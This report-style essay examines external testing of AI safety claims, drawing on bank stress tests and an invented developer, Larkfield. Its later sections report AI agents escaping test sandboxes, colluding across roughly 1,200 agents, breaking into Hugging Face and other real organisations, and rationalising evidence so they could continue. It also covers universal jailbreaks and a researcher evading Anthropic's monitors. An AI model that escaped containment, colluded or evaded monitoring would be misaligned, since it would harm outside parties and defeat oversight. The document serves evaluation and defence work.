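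Bank supervisors usually describe the right severity as "severe but plausible". The Federal Reserve generally sets the unemployment peak at 10% or more, even in good times, when borrowers look safer than they are. A severe scenario for an AI system could involve more skilled attackers, weaker defences, more time or more attempts. The tester should set these conditions before seeing how the system performs, and should check that they suit the claim. A stress test shows how much damage would follow if the bad conditions occurred, but the tester interprets Larkfield's $20 million limit as an average over many years, good and bad. Suppose L-5 would add $12 million in nine years out of ten and $60 million in the tenth. The average is $16.8 million, so the claim holds, even though the severe scenario alone gives three times the limit.

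One scenario is rarely enough. In the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2023, interest rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. Rates were actually rising, and the resulting losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank, which was not part of the test. No single scenario can have rates moving both ways. The Federal Reserve has since explored other scenarios, including high inflation with a weak economy and the failure of large non-bank firms, without using the results to set capital requirements. Purely as a practical way to manage a budget, an AI tester could stop adding scenarios when several new ones in a row neither raise the estimated harm nor reveal a new bottleneck.

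### Secret or published

The Federal Reserve kept only part of its US bank tests secret. It announced each year's scenario by 15 February and described its models in outline, but did not publish them in full. It applied the scenario to balance sheets from the end of the previous December, so a bank could not improve its result by selling its worst loans after seeing the scenario. Turk argued that the most important parts of the tests should aim for "maximal opacity".

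According to Barr's speech, some banks used their advance knowledge of the test in the late 2010s to buy short-term protection against a deep recession similar to the one in it. The protection was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn it would have become too expensive to renew. Barr also expects banks to object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favour, so that public comment slowly weakens the test. Models that are hard to change also go out of date. Barr says this happened with the official stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. The tests became formulaic and missed the companies' growing risks. The government had to take over both companies in 2008.

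Banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 over the secrecy of its stress tests, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite comments on its scenarios every year. Waller (2025) supported the proposal in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* as a way to improve accountability, confidence in the tests' fairness, and the models. The Federal Reserve added that banks could plan better if they understood their requirements. In response to the worry about gaming, the House Financial Services Committee said in a statement that if banks can use published models to do better on the test without becoming safer, the models must be faulty.

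The first round of public comment drew five comments, and the final scenarios were "substantially similar" to the proposed ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026). However, the Federal Reserve froze capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the freeze the stagnation he had predicted. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June results than in any test since the 2020 reform. The result did not change any bank's capital requirement.

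On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted six to one to adopt the reform, which provides for annual comment on scenarios and models and averages results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that averaging begins in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr voted against the reform. It is too early to tell whether gaming will increase.

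The committee's argument is somewhat persuasive for banks but weaker for AI. A bank model covers much of what a bank owns, so a perfect model would leave little to exploit. An AI scenario covers only a small sample of what people might do with a system, and a developer could train the system to refuse the requests in the scenario without training it to refuse similar ones. A published AI scenario might also give criminals ideas, unlike a bank scenario about falling house prices.

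A tester can separate the parts that need to be public from those that need to be secret. It could publish the types of harm, the severity, the scoring rules and the risk model in advance, and keep the exact tasks and practice networks secret until the developer has fixed the version to be tested. The US bank tests used to follow this timing. Afterwards the tester should show the developer the tasks and let it challenge them, but show the most dangerous details only to people who need them. The tester would then have to write new tasks for the next system, so secrecy creates more work.

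### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks have decades of records showing how many borrowers default when unemployment rises. Nobody has comparable records of harm from AI systems, and what people can do with these systems keeps changing as new models are released. Even bank tests are weak where past data are of little use. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* gives cyber events as one example.

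Banks can also measure their losses in a common unit. Losses on mortgages, credit cards and trading all reduce capital, and a regulator can respond by requiring more of it. Deaths, stolen money and loss of control over an AI system have no common unit, and a developer could not hold a reserve to absorb a pandemic. The L-5 case is unusually close to banking because ransomware losses are measured in dollars and insurers keep records of them. For a scenario about a new biological weapon, a tester can use the banks' rules on timing, independence and publication, but not their way of calculating losses.

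Barr notes that the Federal Reserve's test leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together. Testing AI developers separately could similarly miss attacks in which criminals use one company's system for one stage and a rival's for the next. At least some common scenarios should therefore allow the attackers to use several systems.

### Too many uses to list

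One objection to scenario testing is that a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for anyone to list. It may help with chemistry, law, programming and romance, a wider range of activities than a bank's. Turk cites a related criticism of bank stress tests by the law professor Mehrsa Baradaran, who argued that hypothetical scenarios can prepare banks for ordinary downturns but not for unprecedented events. Turk replied that every rule rests on assumptions about the future, so abandoning scenarios would not remove the problem. That is true, but the list of scenarios would still be incomplete.

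Testers can start by ranking the system's uses by how much each could contribute to the declared harm. They need scenarios only for the uses that could contribute substantially, and the broad bands proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues suit this first sorting. For Larkfield's claim, the tester can ignore chemistry and romance. Ranking works less well for a claim that a system poses no catastrophic risk of any kind, and its quality depends on the people doing it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that blind spots in the assessment method can keep risks hidden.

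Reserved scenarios, which the developer has never seen, help to show whether good results extend beyond the cases it prepared for. Testers can also use them to estimate roughly how often the system's safeguards fail. Suppose a tester writes a large pool of scenarios, draws 30 at random, and finds that the safeguards hold in all of them. If the safeguards failed in 10% of the pool, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 draws would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate across the pool is below 10%. However, this result doesn't cover scenarios that nobody thought to include, and a failure rate just below 10% might still be far too high for the most serious harms.

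To find those missing scenarios, testers have to search without a script. Red teamers, or other AI systems working for them, can use part of the budget to look for any route to serious harm. Testers can turn these findings into new scenarios, and after release they can do the same with reports of real incidents. Neither source gives a probability for what remains undiscovered, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample margin in the estimate. The margin can be smaller for a narrow claim like Larkfield's, because a careful tester can probably cover most of the important routes.

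## Choosing the tester and securing access

To test Larkfield's claim about L-5, a tester needs a version of the system with its safeguards switched off, which customers can't buy and only Larkfield can supply. Every developer has this kind of leverage over its testers, whoever pays them, because a tester that embarrasses a developer may find it hard to get access to its next model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes three functions of third-party assessment: confirming a developer's findings, making them more robust by testing in other ways, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Independence matters most for confirmation and less for expertise, since a developer that only needs a virologist can hire one it already trusts.

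### Who could do the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded government institutes. They can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which helps them test a claim that a model is no use to someone building a weapon. But both have needed a developer's agreement to test a model before release. They publish some results and give others only to the developer. Their priorities also depend on the government of the day. Both began as an "AI Safety Institute", and in 2025 their governments removed "safety" from the names. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to do well.

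METR is the best-known nonprofit tester. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and its funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK institute. However, Anthropic did choose METR. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

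Some critics think METR is too close to the companies it tests. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside.

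The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, meant to deal with testers' conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors to a tester can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop a tester from worrying about whether the developer will invite it back.

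These criticisms of the rules are fair, but they don't show that any particular finding was wrong. Few people can do this work, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the developers, so banning all such ties would leave hardly any testers. How a tester handles bad news is more informative than whether it has such ties. METR, for example, published its doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold.

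Commercial firms can probably expand faster than charities. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead work on testing Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when they trust AI more. Financial auditing shows how other business can compromise a tester. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid the company's debts. A company that picks its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent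 this.

Under an industry levy, every developer would pay into a fund, and a separate body would choose and pay the testers. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation of AI has no settled funding system, so the evidence on levies comes from other fields. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment on the auditors who measure factories' pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of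 the central fund.

Fees can also corrupt the body that collects them if companies can choose whom to pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders had some choice of federal regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that office. A levy for AI testing would need a single collector, which would still need some way to make developers grant access.

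### What each kind of access can check

The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists several kinds of technical access a developer might give outsiders. The most basic is the interface that customers use, with its filters on. A developer can also switch off the filters, or provide a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Beyond that, it can let testers train the model further, or read and change its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). A tester may also want things that no interface provides, such as usage records and conversations with the staff who built the system.

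| Access | Claims the tester can check | What the tester still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | How often the released safeguards fail | What the model could do without them |
| Version without safeguards | Whether the model has a dangerous ability, and how much it helps an attacker | How people really use the model, and whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it |
| Internal reasoning, activations and logs | Whether the model misbehaves in training or in use, and whether monitoring catches it | Why the company made its decisions, and anything it did not record |
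| Staff and documents | Whether the company follows its procedures, and whether its public reasoning matches its private reasoning | Anything the staff do not know or will not tell |

When a model refuses to help with a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it could have helped. Testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore requires access to the version without safeguards. An evaluator with full internal access still has to try the ordinary product when testing claims about safeguards, because those claims concern what ordinary customers can get past.

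Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text may show that a model considered cheating or suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in May that outside evaluators need to examine models from the inside, because a deceptive model that can recognise tests might look harmless in them.

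Some declared claims are about the company itself. For example, no test through an ordinary account could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractor traffic. A tester would have needed the logs or an employee who knew about the gap. Apollo Research adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the most severe risks may arise inside the developer long before release. A test of the finished product would have come too late in the best-known case, in which OpenAI models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

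Documents alone can help a tester a good deal. For its review of Anthropic's February report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With this material, METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic had collected the right evidence.

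Testing Larkfield's claim requires only some of this access. The tester needs ordinary accounts, a version without safeguards, and the logs. The logs would show how long Larkfield takes to suspend a criminal's account and whether criminals also reach L-5 through other companies' products. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, and asking for them would give Larkfield a reasonable ground for refusing.

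### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two reports can reach the same conclusion when one tester checked everything and the other believed what the company said. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart.

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. In January 2026 this was the peak of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general.
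- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company. They propose it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. Auditors take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems, processes and risks. Brundage and colleagues do not consider this feasible yet.
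- **AAL-4** is continuous, and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

The levels grade the audit, not the system, so an AAL-2 audit might conclude with great confidence that a system is dangerous. A low level may be enough for a narrow claim. Larkfield's claim is about one product and one kind of crime, and AAL-1 would be enough for most of it. But at AAL-1 the tester largely has to trust Larkfield that, apart from the missing safeguards, the L-5 it receives is the one customers will use. The tester can compare the two versions on harmless tasks, which would expose a crude substitution but perhaps not a subtle one.

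An audit can also go out of date within days, as software and users change. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If Larkfield changed its filters a month after the test, the measured failure rate would no longer count as evidence about L-5, even if Larkfield thought the new filters were better.

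### Evaluators inside the company

During 2026 a few evaluators began to work inside developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. In the first, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

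In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies also signed a White House accord in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. None of these statements settled what evaluators could see or publish.

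Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects: how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for any access it refused. The assessment would be continuous, and at least once a quarter the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence, doubts and any recommendations the developer had not carried out. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. This programme focuses on dangers inside the company, so it would not by itself test a claim like Larkfield's, which concerns customers.

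On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. Developers must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
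2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. The developer may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
4. Developers must not retaliate against unflattering findings, and funding should continue after them.
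5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The second condition is an easy way to guard against the closeness that worries METR's critics, because several organisations are less likely than one to overlook the same thing out of friendship. The ban on other significant business might rule out a large consulting firm, depending on how much other work it does for the developer.

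Later that month the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The title states the main reservation about this access, and the article raises the question of how to make sure the results are useful. An evaluator with a company laptop still needs a precise claim, a test that could contradict it and a way for other people to check the result. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

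A tester can have extensive access and still be unable to publish most of its best evidence, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't challenge METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. The public gets a second opinion from people who saw the material, which is much better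 than the company's word alone, but still has to trust the evaluators.

OpenAI moved later and offered assessors less. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles it published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to expert help than to an outside check.

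The nonprofit Transluce has disclosed its terms with unusual openness. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December. They can read the full reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but its complete findings go to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

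These terms do well by the open letter's standards on payment and access to the board. They fall short on publication because they ban publishing results about internal models, which outsiders have no other way to test.

Six people at Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from the publication of office gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of information that an evaluator goes inside to find.

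In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is true that no standards exist, but Altman made the promise knowing of none he could rely on. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding.

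By early December, one developer had given one evaluator something close to employee access, and another had begun narrower pilots with four organisations. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's terms but still welcomes the programme because the company took it on voluntarily. Because the programme is voluntary, nobody could stop OpenAI from ending it.

### Leaks, and the price of preventing them

Developers have a serious reason to limit access. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a tester's notes on how to get past a filter, or on which steps of a weapon recipe a model got right, would directly help a criminal. Small organisations are also easier targets than large companies. METR reported two notable security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access only to AI models that were already public.

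Charnock and colleagues reply that secrets are safer when evaluators work on site. Nothing sensitive has to leave the building, and the developer can vet the evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, control what they take home and make them wait before joining a competitor. Several thousand employees already see the same material every day, so half a dozen vetted visitors add little to the risk of a leak. The objection is stronger against handing weights to an outside laboratory, but few tests of a declared claim require that.

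Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators on site will come across more trade secrets, sometimes by accident. The greater drawback is that working on site makes evaluators less independent. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, yet people who use its laptops, desks and internal tools depend on it for their daily work. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. That should give the evaluators better information, but it may also make it harder for them to write a harsh report about people they work alongside.

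Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He concluded that they had been too deferential to the banks. Those examiners had legal powers and a public employer, and METR has neither. Rotating staff between companies would help, as would having a second team outside the building check the first team's conclusions. A waiting period before an evaluator could take a job at the company would address one of Bak-Coleman's complaints.

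The invented tester can avoid much of this because its claim is narrow. It is a nonprofit, and Larkfield pays the whole fee to a third party before the work starts, so the findings cannot affect the fee. The tester opens ordinary accounts from its own office under names Larkfield does not know. It also spends two weeks on Larkfield's premises testing the version without safeguards, using its own practice network. Larkfield may reject a member of the team only for a stated security reason. After the tests, Larkfield has 30 days to fix any weakness and ask for redactions. The tester then publishes its findings, with a note on anything it had to leave out.

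Larkfield refuses interviews with staff but hands over six months of records of suspended accounts, with names removed. These show when its software flagged each account and when an employee suspended it. They don't cover criminals the software never flagged, so the tester will have to rely on its own attempts for those cases.

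## Running the scenarios on the system

Developers go on changing a model up to its release and often afterwards, so the tester first has to fix which L-5 it is testing. A model can improve a good deal under an unchanged name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three. A later saved version of the same model succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

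The tester records the model's identifier, Larkfield's standing instructions to the model, the tools connected to it, the filter settings and the date. The tester can't inspect the weights, so it asks Larkfield for a digital fingerprint of the weights file and a signed statement that customers will get the same weights. After release, the tester repeats some of its tasks through ordinary accounts to check whether they did.

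Next the tester writes a plan and lodges a dated copy with a third party. The tester has already decided that a modelled outcome above $20 million a year would contradict Larkfield's claim, but many smaller choices could still change the result. The plan therefore sets out what counts as getting into the network, how many teams will try, and when the tester may throw out a run. It also sets when testing will end, because a tester who could stop at any time could stop after a lucky streak. Stopping once an estimate is precise enough is less open to abuse, and AISI has published a tool that does this. Under the plan, the tester will call the result inconclusive if the range of uncertainty around the modelled outcome includes $20 million.

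### Keeping the system inside the test

The practice network has to be realistic enough that success on it is evidence of what L-5 could do on a real network, and closed enough that L-5 cannot reach a real firm from it. In the two weeks from 21 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real parties outside the tests.

OpenAI's disclosure concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of the tasks in the hacking test they were taking may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning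 and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic then searched its own past tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside firm's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it wasn't. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

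At first Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later concluded, in a fuller assessment, that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran one model, Mythos 5, from points in that record. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A tester should therefore be wary of taking a model's written reasoning as proof of what it believed. The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

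AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where the task could be solved as intended.

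The developers' misuse filters were off in all these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence about what ordinary customers would see. They are strong evidence that testers had relied too much on a single barrier. Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

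- The test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself.
- Before testing starts, the tester checks that the environment is closed, has the model try to get out under close supervision, and confirms that each task can be solved.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They put limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), since a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.
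- A monitor follows every run as it happens and ends any run in which the model goes outside its limits.

AISI had no such monitor. Its general security systems raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped everything within about an hour.

A closed network is less realistic, because real criminals can look things up and download tools. For L-5, the tester copies the usual tools onto the practice network beforehand and lets the human participants search the web on a separate computer. This still loses some realism, but an accident would do far more harm to the people attacked. Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, so one tester's mistake can also make other testers lose access for a while.

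### An agent working alone

The easiest test to repeat gives the system a goal on a practice network and no human help. The simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed three times in ten has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

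Such a figure depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a system can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit. In another set of hacking tasks, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too. A tester who had kept the cap might have mistaken its effect for a limit of the model. Poor tools, clumsy instructions and too few attempts can also make a system look less capable than it is.

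A developer could object that unlimited elicitation exaggerates the danger, since a petty criminal won't spend what a government laboratory spends. This objection is fair for Larkfield's claim, which concerns criminals with basic skills and ordinary accounts. The tester can address it by reporting results at several budgets, including one that such criminals could afford. The report should also include the results at higher budgets, because computing gets cheaper and a skilled person can package a good method for unskilled people to use.

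The test setting can also overstate what a model could do in a real attack. AISI's network had nobody defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Failures also need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. That failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment, and the later version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. In general, a success proves that a system has at least that much ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, while a failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right approach.

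For L-5, the tester uses solo runs mainly as a rehearsal, because they are cheap and expose broken tasks before 360 people attempt them.

### People with and without the model

Larkfield's claim is about how much L-5 helps people, which a controlled trial can measure directly. The tester randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance.

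In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site ran such a trial with 153 beginners in laboratory biology, having registered its plan in advance. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks (69% succeeded at growing cells, for instance, compared with 55% of the other group), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6.

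The result is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling a beginner's chances. When only about one person in seventeen finishes, even a fairly large trial can hardly detect a difference in completion rates. The separate tasks were more informative, which is a good reason to measure each stage of a scenario. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind current ones.

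Asking people whether the model helped them may save money, but their answers can be wrong. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and the speeds would be different today, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at judging their own speed.

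For L-5 the tester recruits 120 teams of three people with basic technical skills. Half the teams, chosen at random, get L-5 with its safeguards off. Each team has 40 hours. A team that hasn't got into the practice network after 20 hours is given a foothold, so that every team produces a result for the second stage. The tester notes in the plan that this probably makes the second stage look harder than it would be for real intruders, who have to get in without being given a foothold and so are likely to be more skilled.

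### Trying to get past the safeguards

The trial shows what L-5 can do for criminals when it helps them fully. The tester then switches to ordinary accounts to find out how often criminals would get that help.

AISI's experts test safeguards by timing how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole class of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second. But they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and once somebody has found one, others can copy it in seconds. Raconteur reports a much broader exercise, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3%, led to harmful behaviour, and every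 model was vulnerable.

The time experts spend does not translate directly into a failure rate for criminals. AISI's testers are more skilled than the people in Larkfield's claim, but there are fewer of them and they have less time. An expert may also have an advantage that the real adversary lacks. A METR researcher, standing in for a misbehaving AI model, attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems and succeeded with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A current model would therefore find it very hard to do the same.

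To measure a rate, the L-5 tester asks people with the skills described in the claim to plan 100 separate attacks on invented firms, each from a new account and with its own approach. They may rephrase their requests as often as they like until Larkfield suspends the account. An expert then judges whether L-5 gave substantial help, including help that looked like ordinary office work. Two specialists spend another week searching for a universal jailbreak. The tester reports their result separately because adding it to the 100 attempts would mix two kinds of attacker.

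### How many runs are enough

Suppose a safeguard holds in every one of *n* independent attempts. It might still fail in some share *p* of all attempts, and the chance of seeing no failures would then be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that remains believable at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard holds in all n runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Forty clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 7.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs in total if one of them fails. For a safeguard against mass casualties, even 0.1% may be too high, and hardly anybody could pay experts for thousands of serious attempts.

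Comparing two groups also requires many teams. If L-5 raised the share of teams that get in from 10% to 20%, the tester would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It can afford 60, enough to reliably detect only a larger difference.

Small samples make the results of real evaluations uncertain too. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at AISI's simulated attack, a gap at least as wide as three successes against six would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed the second simulation, which the older one never did, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

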